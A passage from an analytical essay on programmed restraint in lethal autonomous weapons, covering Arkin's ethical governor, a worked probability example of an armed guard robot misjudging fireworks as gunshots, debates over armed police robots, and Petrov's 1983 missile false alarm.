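The most serious objection is that the governor leaves the hard part, recognising the target, to other software. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and report how uncertain it is, but they acknowledge that this is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

They reply that the better sensors and faster processing Arkin originally cited should eventually let machines do better than people. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin considers the goal attainable, "but not soon and not easily". More sensors will help only if they provide independent evidence, which the second Patriot battery's report on the F/A-18 probably did not.

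Arkin also limits where such robots should operate. In a statement published by the public radio programme The World (2013), he wrote that he meant them for specialised missions such as countering snipers or clearing buildings. He intended them for "total war scenarios", not for places with many civilians. This limit is sensible because the robot would have fewer people to misidentify. But a robot that counters snipers has to recognise gunfire, and people often shelter in the buildings that soldiers clear.

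A governor could still prevent some errors even if recognition doesn't improve. In Florida, everybody knew that Marquis Jackson was handcuffed in the back of a patrol car. A prohibition on shooting anyone in handcuffs would have protected him, however much the acorn sounded like a gunshot. The drawback is that it would also have protected a handcuffed man who really did have a gun. A ban on attacks inside cities would have stopped the drone at Zaporizhzhia, if its owners had wanted such a ban. This kind of rule would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot software had labelled it a missile, which no prohibition would protect.

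### Can a program apply the law of war?

Legal rules are also difficult to write as code. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin himself gives four reasons that researchers widely accept: the rules are abstract, their terms mean different things in different contexts, the actions they require can be vague, and they often conflict.

The cemetery rule avoids most of these problems because a program can compare a target's position with a map. Proportionality is much harder because a commander has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The prototype handles this by having people choose a level of importance for the target and a limit on harm for each level. The program then does the arithmetic, but people make the legal judgement when they choose those numbers before the mission. That judgement can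 become out of date if, for instance, the enemy starts to retreat and the convoy matters less.

Arkin replies that a robot needs only to follow the rules in narrow, well-understood situations, not to have a human being's full moral abilities. He calls this bounded morality. He and his colleagues also point out that the laws of war and rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid, so ordinary logic is enough to represent them.

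This reply works best for prohibitions. They cannot conflict with one another in this design, because a robot that holds fire obeys all of them. A prohibition also overrides any obligation it conflicts with. The difficulty returns when the robot's job is to protect people, because people may die if it holds fire, and the program has no rule for weighing those deaths against the prohibition.

### Cover for weapons without a governor

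Another objection is that Arkin's work gives armies and manufacturers a respectable argument for autonomous weapons, which they can use to sell weapons that have no governor. Foundation's co-founder already uses a similar argument for his company's humanoid soldiers.

Arkin replies that such weapons are coming whether or not anyone studies how to restrain them, and that some already exist. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, followed by a careful, gradual introduction. These conditions go well beyond what manufacturers usually promise. He describes his own prototype as "baby-steps" and does not claim that an army could use it. He believes existing law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants.

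Arkin states these conditions, so he can't fairly be called careless, but others can still repeat his conclusion without them. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. If he is right, a requirement to install a governor would be at least as hard to enforce, since an owner could remove the software after an inspection.

The governor could also be used on a remotely controlled weapon. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan suggest that when an operator is controlling the robot directly, the system could display a warning about any rule the shot would break and require a second pull of the trigger. This could provide much of the governor's protection while a person still made the decision. The benefits of programmed restraint are a reason to install it on armed machines, but they don't by themselves support removing the operator.

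### Fewer errors than human soldiers

In the article described in section one, Arkin writes that he does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but is convinced that they can behave more ethically than soldiers. In his later essay, he adds that they should do this without accomplishing less of the mission. This condition matters because a robot that never fires would never shoot anyone wrongly but would be useless as a guard.

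This standard is reasonable in principle. If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers would have killed in the same situations, rejecting them for being imperfect would lead to more civilian deaths. But it is difficult to compare the two in the same situations. A robot that works only in empty deserts will have a better record than soldiers in a crowded city, even if it is worse at recognising people. A fair test would have to put both through the same encounters and count misses as well as false alarms.

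The test would also have to be large. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot in 1 of every 1,000 doubtful encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does better, testers would need about 3,000 encounters with no wrongful shots. They would have to repeat at least part of the test after each software update.

In a survey that Arkin's laboratory carried out for the Army project, 66% of participants thought robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers (Arkin, 2009, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*). Military participants and policymakers were more likely than others to favour equal standards. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a positive attitude towards robots, so the result doesn't represent the public, but hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain it.

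In the same survey, 69% thought robots would make it easier to start wars. If they are right, robots could meet Arkin's standard in every battle and still increase civilian deaths, because there would be more battles.

### Later research and use

Other researchers have taken up the idea of a separate software layer that checks a robot's actions, mostly for peaceful purposes. Arkin's chapter for UNODA describes several examples. His laboratory adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that watches people with early Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The robot follows rules from occupational therapy manuals and intervenes when the relationship between patient and caregiver starts to deteriorate. Researchers in Bristol built a layer that predicts the consequences of a robot's planned actions, and tested it on two small humanoids. A British project uses mathematical methods to check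 that an uncrewed civilian aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available, for example when fuel is low.

The closest military example is from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers use constraints to keep uncrewed undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during searches. A vehicle can check such a rule by comparing its position with a chart, so it does not need to recognise people.

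Arkin wrote in 2017 that the field was still in the early stages of basic research, and that use in battle was probably "a decade or two away". Communications of the ACM had earlier reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department would use his system, "if ever". Militaries may have built similar programs since then without outsiders knowing, because armies seldom publish the software that controls their weapons. The Ukrainian officials who described the Zaporizhzhia drone's software mentioned a list of things to attack but no list of things to spare.

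## A worked example: a guard robot hears a bang

A hypothetical armed robot is guarding the entrance to an office building at night when its microphone picks up a loud bang. All figures here for its sensors, its surroundings and the people near it are assumptions. The robot has a flash sensor, a camera and the gunshot detector from section one, whose alarm is right 8.7% of the time when 1 bang in 500 is a gunshot. Whether it fires at somebody with a firework depends on how its designers combine the three readings and what else they let it do when the combined result is unclear.

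### A flash and an apparent gun

Suppose the alarm sounds and the sensor also detects a flash. Flashes accompany 60% of gunshots and 6% of all other bangs, so a flash has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the flash were independent of the alarm, it would raise the odds of a gunshot from 95:998 to 950:998, and the probability to 48.8%.

This is wrong because the 6% is an average over all harmless bangs, including dropped pallets and slammed doors, which don't flash. The microphone has already filtered out most of those. The bangs that still cause false alarms are mostly fireworks, which flash about as often as guns do. Of the 95 true alarms in 50,000 bangs, 57 come with a flash. At the 6% rate, only 60 of the 998 false alarms would come with one, but if 60% of them flash, 599 do. The probability of a gunshot is then 57/(57 + 599), or 8.7%, the same as before the flash.

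Now the camera detects what looks like a gun in someone's hand. Suppose this happens after 80% of gunshots and 1% of harmless bangs, and that the 1% rate also holds for harmless bangs that fool the microphone. The likelihood ratio is then 80.

| Evidence so far | Correct probability of a gunshot | Flash treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Alarm and flash | 8.7% | 48.8% |
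| Alarm, flash and apparent gun | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The 1% also needs checking, because someone letting off fireworks may be holding a cardboard tube or a long lighter, which a camera could mistake for a gun in the dark. If that happened in 5% of firework cases, the correct probability would be 60.4%, not 88.4%. Even a real gun doesn't prove that the person holding it fired it, because he may be a security guard who drew it when he heard the bang.

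Manufacturers do combine sound with flash detection. Onofrio (2026), in *Speeding Response When Shots Are Fired*, writes that detectors using sound alone are prone to false alerts from fireworks, and that adding infrared sensing increases confidence. He is the chief technology officer of a company that makes gunshot detectors, and his article gives no false-alarm rates. An infrared sensor might help if it could distinguish a gun's very brief flash from the longer burn of many fireworks. If it responded to 60% of gunshots and only 6% of the fireworks that cause false alerts from the microphone, the multiplier of 10 and the 98.7% would both be right. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the sensor responds to those fireworks, rather than to harmless bangs in general.

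A flash sensor can also miss the shot. *Descriptor* (2026), a paper on a collection of gunshot recordings, notes that optical sensors need a line of sight, which microphones don't. The flash detector Scott built for soldiers (*Muzzle flash localization for the dismounted soldier*, 2015) covers about 29 degrees from side to side, so a robot would need 13 of them to watch all the way around.

### How much a second report is worth

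The firework is an extreme case, since the flash adds nothing at all. Most pairs of sensors share some of their errors, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of what several such reports are worth. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8, and however many more the designer adds, they will never be worth more than 2.

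Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote this formula and work out exact answers for a simpler case. A hidden fact was either true or false, and two sources each gave three reports about it. Each report was right 65% of the time. When the errors were independent, three agreeing reports from one source multiplied the odds by 6.4. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the three reports were worth 1.7 independent reports and multiplied the odds by only 2.9. When the reports were copies, all three were worth one report.

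The experimenters then gave the reports to four language models and told them to count each source once. This is a common remedy for double counting, but it can also discount independent evidence. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports but better with copies. A designer who told a guard robot to ignore the flash whenever the microphone had sounded an alarm would be taking the same risk. That rule is right for fireworks, but if most false alarms came from slammed doors, the robot would ignore useful evidence and miss more gunmen.

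### Three firing thresholds

The section-one formula gives a firing threshold of 50% if a mistaken shot and a missed attacker count equally, 95.2% if the mistaken shot counts 20 times as much, and 99.0% if it counts 100 times as much. At a probability of 88.4%, only the robot with the 50% threshold fires. If the designers treat the flash as independent and get 98.7%, the robot with the 95.2% threshold fires too, but the one with the 99.0% threshold still does not.

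Suppose a different attacker fires each of the 100 gunshots among the same 50,000 bangs. The 50% robot fires whenever it has both an alarm and an apparent gun, so it fires at 76 attackers and about 10 harmless people, and doesn't fire at the other 24 attackers. If the 95.2% robot combines the evidence correctly, no set of these three readings reaches its threshold, so it fires at no harmless people and at none of the 100 attackers.

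When the flash is counted twice, the robot with the 95.2% threshold fires at 46 attackers and 6 harmless people, although its designers would expect it to hit a harmless person less than once. Under their 20-to-1 weighting, the 6 mistaken shots count for 120 and the 54 missed attackers for 54, a total loss of about 174. A robot that never fired would miss all 100 attackers, for a loss of 100, so the error in combining the sensors made this robot worse than an unarmed one despite its cautious threshold.

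If the 50% robot double-counts the flash, it also comes close to firing, reaching 48.8% before the camera has reported anything. If 1 in 470 bangs were gunshots instead of 1 in 500, the same error would bring it to 50.3%, and it would fire after a bang and a flash, with no sign of a gun.

### Waiting, warning and asking a person

The robot can also look for more evidence before it decides. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood lists this among the arguments people make for autonomous weapons.

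One way is to wait for another bang, since gunfire usually has a steadier rhythm than firecrackers. Suppose half of attackers fire again at a steady pace within three seconds, and only 5% of the harmless people who have got this far produce a similar pattern. Hearing that pattern raises the probability that the person is an attacker from 88.4% to 98.7%, and this time the figure is correct. The 95.2% robot can now fire at 38 attackers, and it fires at a harmless person about once in 100,000 bangs. But it doesn't stop attackers who fire only once or fire irregularly, and those it does stop have each fired at least one more shot first.

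Another way is to shout a warning. The United Nations' Basic Principles on police use of firearms, adopted in 1990, require officers to identify themselves and give a clear warning with enough time for people to respond, unless this would put the officers at undue risk or endanger others. The first exception would hardly apply to a robot alone with a suspect, since no officer would be at risk. The philosopher Peter Asaro reprints the principles in a preliminary draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016).

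Suppose 80% of harmless people raise their hands or drop what they are holding, and 10% of attackers do. If someone doesn't comply, the probability that he is an attacker rises to 97.2%. Of the 76 attackers with visible guns, about 8 surrender and the 95.2% robot fires at the other 68. It also fires at 2 harmless people who didn't comply, perhaps because they were deaf, wearing headphones or too frightened to think. Asaro mentions deaf people whom police shot for not following spoken orders. In Chicago, the boy with the firework ran off before he came back to explain. Asaro also worries that a machine acting on a prediction of human behaviour may provoke what it predicts, and a teenager would have good reason to run from a robot that aimed a gun at him.

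A person could also check before the robot fires. Suppose the reviewer approves a shot against 90% of the attackers and 5% of the harmless people that the robot refers to her. Her approval raises the probability that the person is an attacker to 99.3%, above even the strictest threshold. But if she takes 30 seconds and the attacker fires every two seconds, he can fire 15 more shots before she answers. Her judgement is also less reliable if she has only the image that fooled the robot. If she approved half of the harmless cases, then for every 100,000 bangs she would approve shots against about 5 harmless people instead of one.

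The table compares these options for the same 50,000 bangs. The loss is 1 for each missed attacker and 20 for each shot at a harmless person. It excludes the harm attackers do during the delay.

| Setting | Attackers stopped, of 100 | Harmless people fired at | Loss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on an alarm and an apparent gun | 76 | 10 | 224 | None |
| Fire if there is also a flash | 46 | 6 | 174 | None |
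| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 100 | None |
| Wait for a steady rhythm | 38 | 0.5 | 72 | At least one more shot |
| Warn first | 76, including 8 who surrender | 2 | 64 | A few seconds |
| Ask a person | 68 | 0.5 | 42 | About 30 seconds |

All three slower options do better than never firing, but a long enough delay could reverse that. If the 30-second delay led to one extra death for each attacker the reviewer stopped, the loss from asking her would be about 110, slightly worse than leaving the robot unarmed. The delay matters much less when nobody is nearby for the attacker to shoot.

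The robot could also retreat. That protects the robot and anyone it might have shot by mistake, but leaves anyone in the building to all 100 attackers. Asaro suggests better uses for a machine that can withstand being hit, such as standing between an attacker and the people he is threatening, or grabbing his weapon. Mistakes would then matter less, since a robot that stood in front of a boy with a firework would do him little harm.

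### Refusing to classify

So far the robot has had to treat every bang as either an attack or a false alarm. It could instead decline to classify doubtful bangs. The theory goes back to Chow (1957), who was designing a machine to recognise characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. In the form given by *Odds Law* (2026), Chow's rule is to give an answer only if the probability that it is right exceeds

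1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error).

If declining costs a twentieth as much as an error, the machine should answer only when it is more than 95% sure.

The guard robot needs two cut-offs because its two kinds of error are not equally harmful. If the penalties are 20 for a mistaken shot, 1 for a missed attacker and 0.1 for declining to classify a bang, it should fire only when the probability of an attacker is above 99.5% and dismiss the bang only when it is below 10%. It would dismiss the lone alarm at 8.7% and decline to classify the case at 88.4%. It would also decline at 98.7%, so these cut-offs protect the person with the firework even if the designers have double-counted the flash. In the 50,000 bangs, it would dismiss 24 attackers as harmless and decline to classify the other 76. Unless declining triggers another response, such as a warning or a call to a reviewer, the robot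 would miss all 100.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that Chow's rule assumes the same penalty every time a machine declines to decide. This is reasonable for a machine that reads characters, because a person can read the rejected ones later. If an armed guard declines, it does almost no harm if the bang was a firework, but it might lead to a death if the bang was a gunshot. The designer would have to set the penalty by multiplying the harm from delay by the probability of an attack, so the penalty would rise as the evidence of an attack got stronger.

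The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a guard robot could require more certainty to call a bang a gunshot than to call it a firework.

Recent experiments with AI models suggest that declining to answer when unsure reduces errors but also loses correct answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When it answered nearly all of them, 23.6% of its answers were wrong. When Ortiz discarded the less confident answers, leaving 63.7% of the questions answered, 9.4% were wrong. That removed about 52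 wrong answers and about 53 right ones. If an armed guard robot's refusals divided the same way, it would have been right in about half of the cases it declined.

Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from 18 to 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concluded that its confidence did not reflect how much evidence it had lost. That would be a serious fault in a robot whose camera had just gone dark. But his results are less alarming than his conclusion, because the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9% with fewer frames, as the model answered only 53.7% of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model. Still, a designer shouldn't rely on the robot's confidence to fall when its view gets worse. A separate check could measure how dark or blocked the image is and stop the robot from classifying anything if the view is too poor.

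*CHASE* (2026) takes a more direct approach and trains a system to decline ambiguous cases, not only those it is likely to get wrong. The test was a simulation that didn't involve guns. A maker of guard robots could copy the method by recording fireworks and gunshots that experts can't tell apart and training the robot to decline on all of them. The robot would then also learn to decline on some real attacks.

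### A holiday with ten times as many bangs

The robot also needs to adjust the base rate for the date. IEEE's *Gunshot detection systems* describes detectors that adjust their probabilities for the time of day, and a guard robot could do the same for holidays. But adjusting the base rate alone is not enough.

Suppose that on ordinary nights about 1,500 of the 49,900 harmless bangs are fireworks, and that these cause all 998 false alarms. About two in three fireworks therefore trigger a false alarm. On a holiday there are 500,000 bangs. The number of gunshots stays the same, and all the extra bangs are fireworks.

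When fireworks make up 90% of all bangs, an alarm and an apparent gun make an attack about 2.5% likely. An engineer who changes only the base rate, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, will calculate 43.2%, because the calculation still uses the microphone's old false-alarm rate of 2%. That rate was low only because fireworks were rare. It is now 60%, so an alarm is only weak evidence of an attack.

If nobody changes the settings, the 50% robot will keep treating such cases as 88.4% likely to be attacks, and will fire at 76 attackers and about 3,000 harmless people. With the correct figure it will hold fire, which spares the harmless people but misses all 100 attackers, including the 76 it would have stopped. If nobody resets it the next morning, it will keep missing attackers. The robot could adjust automatically by counting bangs, but a long gun battle also produces a lot of bangs, so it could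 wrongly hold fire during one.

### A thousand identical robots

The 50,000 ordinary bangs could be spread across 1,000 identical robots that each hear 50. Together the robots raise 95 true alarms and 998 false ones, about one false alarm per robot. If they all use the 50% threshold, they fire at about 10 harmless people. At least 990 owners therefore see no mistaken shot, and may reasonably conclude that their robot works well. Only someone with the whole fleet's records could see the pattern of mistaken shots.

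A firework that this robot mistakes for a gunshot will probably fool every other robot running the same software, whereas a thousand human guards would not all make the same mistakes. Anyone who discovers which brand of firework does this can set off alarms wherever the robots are in use. Because the software is identical, a single update can correct the fault in every robot overnight, but it can also introduce a new one just as quickly.

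The robots may also mislead each other. Suppose three of them hear the same firework and share their alarms. If they treat each alarm as independent evidence, they multiply the odds of a gunshot by 47.5 three times, and the probability rises to 99.5%. That is above all three thresholds, although no camera has detected a gun. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for dependent reports treats the three alarms as equivalent to about 1.07 independent ones, and the probability is only about 11%. The formula isn't exact for alarms, but 11% is much closer to the truth than 99.5%.

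A false alarm can also spread by raising the base rate that other robots use. Suppose one robot wrongly reports a gunman, and the others then assume that half of all nearby bangs are gunshots. The next firework that fools one of them will seem 97.9% likely to be a gunshot, which is enough for the robot with the 95.2% threshold to fire. If the others treat its alarm as confirmation of the first, the whole fleet may stay on alert until the fireworks end.

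The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that robots become overconfident if they combine two data streams as though they were independent when one already contains measurements from the other. It recommends that, where possible, robots share the difference between what each measured and what it expected, instead of their full estimates, because these differences are closer to independent. Otherwise, they can use conservative methods that avoid this overconfidence however much the data overlap, but are less precise. A guard robot using these methods may miss some threats, because three alarms about a real gunman would also count for little more than one.

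### When only the robot is in danger

Suppose the building is empty and the street is deserted except for one person holding what looks like a gun. The robot is the only thing he could damage. The threshold for firing then depends on how much weight its designers give to losing the robot.

Section one set the loss from a wrongful killing at $2 million and the price of a robot at $20,000, which gives a firing threshold of 99.0%. At 88.4%, the robot would hold fire unless its designers valued it at more than about $263,000, a plausible value for an early prototype. If the designers double-counted the flash, a robot worth about $26,000 would fire to save itself. Revising the robot's replacement cost could therefore change whether it shoots someone.

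In his draft, Asaro rejects this kind of calculation. He argues that robots would have no right to defend themselves with violent or lethal force, because they are not persons and "are only threatened with damage". They could use such force only when a person was under threat. In the formula, this sets the loss from a miss to zero whenever no person is in danger, so the threshold becomes 100% and the robot never fires. Missed threats would then result in some broken robots. Human rights law also rules out using lethal force just to save a robot. According to Human Rights Watch, lethal force must be necessary to protect human life, a last resort and proportionate to the threat.

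I think Asaro is right about this case, which is unusual because the rule doesn't depend on how well the robot recognises gunfire. Even if the person is shooting, the robot has no good reason to kill him. He might also have a good reason for attacking it. Froomkin and Colangelo's *Self-Defense Against Robots* examines when US law lets people use force against robots that threaten them or only seem to. Someone who sees an armed machine turn towards him after a firework goes off could attack it in the belief that he is defending his own life.

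Deciding when only the robot is at risk is difficult because a gunman may be shooting at it to get at the people behind it. If the robot can't tell whether the building is empty, its designers have to choose what it assumes. If it always assumes that somebody is inside, it can fire in self-defence even when nobody else is at risk, but if it always assumes the building is empty, it may stand by during an attack. A safer version would require positive evidence of a person in danger before the robot could fire, but would miss attacks on people its sensors couldn't detect.

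Asaro also asks whether designers should decide, on the public's behalf, how certain a police robot must be about a person's intentions. He argues that they could not responsibly copy American rules, many of which fall short of the UN's principles by allowing force merely to make someone obey an order or to stop a suspect fleeing. In his published paper, *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), he calls this the "deadly design problem" and asks researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people.

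### Should police robots carry weapons at all?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation goes further and wants a ban on all armed police robots, whether a person or software controls them and whether they carry bullets or tear gas. It points out that police technologies, including gunshot detectors, often produce false positives, and that an armed autonomous machine would make those errors far more dangerous. It also expects police to use weapons bought for emergencies in ordinary cases. It cites the cell-site simulator, a phone-tracking device developed for battlefields and later used to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

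The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium instead. Its draft rules would bar police from using a robot to injure or even physically threaten anyone, at least until a task force had studied the subject. It argues for this because police are too well shielded from liability and there is too little research on how such robots affect people. The project also reports the argument that a robot with a less-lethal weapon could save lives by keeping officers at a safe distance.

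That argument is stronger when a person decides whether to use the weapon. If a robot decides, a less-lethal weapon lowers the firing threshold because a mistake does less harm. If stunning a harmless person counts as being as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold drops from 95.2% to 50%, and a robot that would never have fired a bullet stuns 10 harmless people in 50,000 bangs. Some of them may be seriously hurt because they fall badly or have weak hearts.

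Real disputes have mostly concerned robots under human control. In 2022 San Francisco's police asked permission to kill people with robots in extreme cases. According to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023), they had 12 working robots that could carry explosives. The proposed policy, as quoted by Marketplace, applied when the public or officers faced an imminent danger of death that outweighed any other use of force. It did not mention danger to the robot, so it was consistent with Asaro's rule. The city's supervisors approved it in a first vote, then sent it back to committee after a week of protests. Police in nearby Oakland dropped a plan to arm robots with shotgun rounds.

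Supporters usually cite the bomb that police delivered by robot in Dallas in 2016. The gunman had already killed five officers and was threatening to kill more. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that often opposes new police powers, said afterwards that using a remote-controlled robot to kill might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. EFF would forbid it even in those situations, because it thinks police would start treating the exception as normal.

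People also disagree about whether robots would make police more or less violent. Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, expects robots to make some threats less immediate, so that officers need deadly force less often. According to an essay on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, having robots available may lead officers to use more force. There is little evidence for either view. Carpenter found no widely reported American case, up to early 2023, in which police had killed anyone else with a robot. That counts somewhat against EFF's prediction, but few departments had armed robots, and public opposition had stopped two that were considering them.

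The police in Dallas had been dealing with a gunman for hours and, unlike the guard robot, did not have to work out from a bang, a flash and a blurry image whether he was one. The errors in this example are therefore no reason to rule out a remote-controlled robot in a case like Dallas, and a ban covering such cases has to rest on EFF's other arguments, such as the risk of wider use. But the errors are a strong reason not to let a robot make the decision after a bang in the street.

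## The 1983 missile alarm: restraint compared with judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

The guard robot in the previous section showed programmed restraint when it held fire. Judgement means recognising that the conditions written in advance do not fit the case, and acting on that. Petrov's reasons seem to have included some restraint and some judgement, so they help to show how much of his decision a program could have copied.

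### Five missiles on a screen

Petrov worked in a bunker near Moscow, where a computer searched satellite data for signs of launches from American missile fields. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike".

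Petrov's job was to report any attack. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that the leadership would need every second. He said that he couldn't move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan". Then he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later he realised that nothing had happened.

By this account Petrov was very frightened, but his fear made him freeze for a moment rather than act on the alarm. The first premise of the case for armed machines is that fear causes many wrongful shootings. It may do so when shooting is the quickest way to feel safe, but Petrov had only a telephone and no weapon to fire.

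Sunlight probably caused the alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for the flames of a handful of missiles. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the light came off the tops of clouds, and a computer program failed to filter out the reflections. The sun, the clouds and the satellites' orbits had to line up in an unusual way. Engineers later reduced the risk by checking the readings against a satellite in a different kind of orbit.

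Most of the details of Petrov's reasoning come from Petrov himself. Podvig (2025) warns in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documents exist on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov said nothing publicly for ten years, and by the time he spoke to the BBC, thirty years after the alarm, he had long known that it was false. Data tapes from the Vincennes showed how badly an honest crew could misremember an aircraft's altitude, but historians have little comparable evidence for checking Petrov's memory.

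### What stood between the alarm and a launch

The BBC says that in the political climate of 1983 a Soviet retaliatory strike would have been "almost certain". Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information".

He bases this on the procedure that followed an alarm. Higher command centres would have had to validate it, and the duty officer at the General Staff would then have called the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after that, the leaders could decide not to respond.

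This was programmed restraint by a whole state, and it depended on the state's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Podvig cites an assumption in a Soviet document that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Soviet leaders could therefore wait without losing the ability to respond. An expendable robot can also wait when it guards only itself. The Soviet Union was already moving towards a faster response in the early 1980s, but even that relied on detecting explosions.

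Soviet officials also discussed an automatic mode, in which a reserve command post would order a launch by itself if it detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. According to Podvig, the idea did not get enough support, and the system never operated that way.

Podvig's account is more persuasive than the BBC's because it explains the steps between an alarm and a launch. In his account, Petrov's decision mattered less to the fate of the world, but it still mattered. A report of an attack would have reached leaders who were already nervous. About three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also mentions a coming NATO exercise and American plans to deploy new missiles in Europe. Issuing the preliminary command would have removed one of the safeguards, and Podvig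 writes that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high".

### Which of Petrov's reasons could have been rules

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. The table pairs each with a rule that might have led a machine to the same decision.

| Petrov's reason | Possible rule | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A real attack would involve hundreds of missiles | Treat a report of only a few missiles as doubtful | An attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership |
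| Nobody else had detected missiles | Require confirmation from a different kind of sensor | The other sensor may not be able to see the missiles yet |
| The system was new and he didn't fully trust it | Give its alerts less weight until it has a record | Somebody has to decide how much less |
| The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks suspiciously well | Distrust alerts that pass every check too easily | A real attack should pass the checks too |
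| He had "a funny feeling in my gut" | None | Nobody can inspect or test it |

A rule based on the number of missiles would have been easy to program, since Soviet software already distinguished a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. A rule requiring confirmation, like the later cross-check between satellites, would also have been easy. But the lack of confirmation in 1983 was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Soviet radars could detect missiles only late in their flight, so they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack either.

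A computer could also have taken into account how rare nuclear attacks are. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm that it rated at the highest reliability on 1 night in 1,000. Even if the system detected every attack, only about 1% of alarms with that rating would be real. If 1% of attacks but 90% of these false alarms involved five or fewer missiles, an alarm showing that few would have about a 0.01% chance of being real.

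Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He may have thought war was close, or he may have been describing how uncertain he felt. Someone would have to choose a program's probabilities, and nobody had data on how nuclear wars begin.

Petrov's suspicion of the checks is the best candidate for judgement. He took the alert's passing every check as evidence against an attack, although the checks were meant to show that an alert was genuine. This makes sense if one fault could satisfy every check at once. Suppose a real launch would pass them all cleanly only 1 time in 20, because real data are messy, while a false alarm caused by a fault early in the system would do so half the time. A clean pass would then divide the odds of an attack by ten.

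An engineer could program that, but only after suspecting that the checks might fail together. The designers had anticipated reflected sunlight and written a filter for it, but they would have needed a further reason to doubt the filter.

A program can allow for faults that its designers have not foreseen. Suppose a program considers only an attack and known faults, and starts by treating them as equally likely. If an attack would produce the observed readings 1 time in 1,000 and a known fault 1 time in a million, the program would conclude that an attack was 99.9% likely. If it also allows for an unforeseen fault that is only a hundredth as likely as an attack beforehand but would produce such readings 1 time in 5, the probability of an attack falls to 33%.

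This resembles what Petrov did, since he rejected the alarm without knowing that sunlight had caused it. The 1 in 5 figure is hard to set because nobody can say what an unknown fault looks like. If the designer sets it too high, the program will dismiss real attacks as false alarms too.

Petrov also had to depart from the protocol, which required the decision to rest on the computer readouts and classed the operators who had seen no missiles as a support service. A machine that followed those instructions would have reported an attack, but one with better instructions might have reported a malfunction without exercising any judgement.

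Petrov's success doesn't show that people can generally be relied on to do the same. He thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have reported an attack if they had been on shift. He had a civilian education, and he said the authorities "were lucky it was me". If he was right about his colleagues, the outcome depended on who was on duty.

### A firefight in which every source agreed

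In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, bases his case for human judgement on a decision that went wrong. He writes that in August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The Rangers had already taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet.

Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

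He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but that a person must make them. His case supports the first claim better than the second. He thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. But a person made the decision, with good soldiers and equipment, and got it wrong, so the case can't show that a machine would have done worse.

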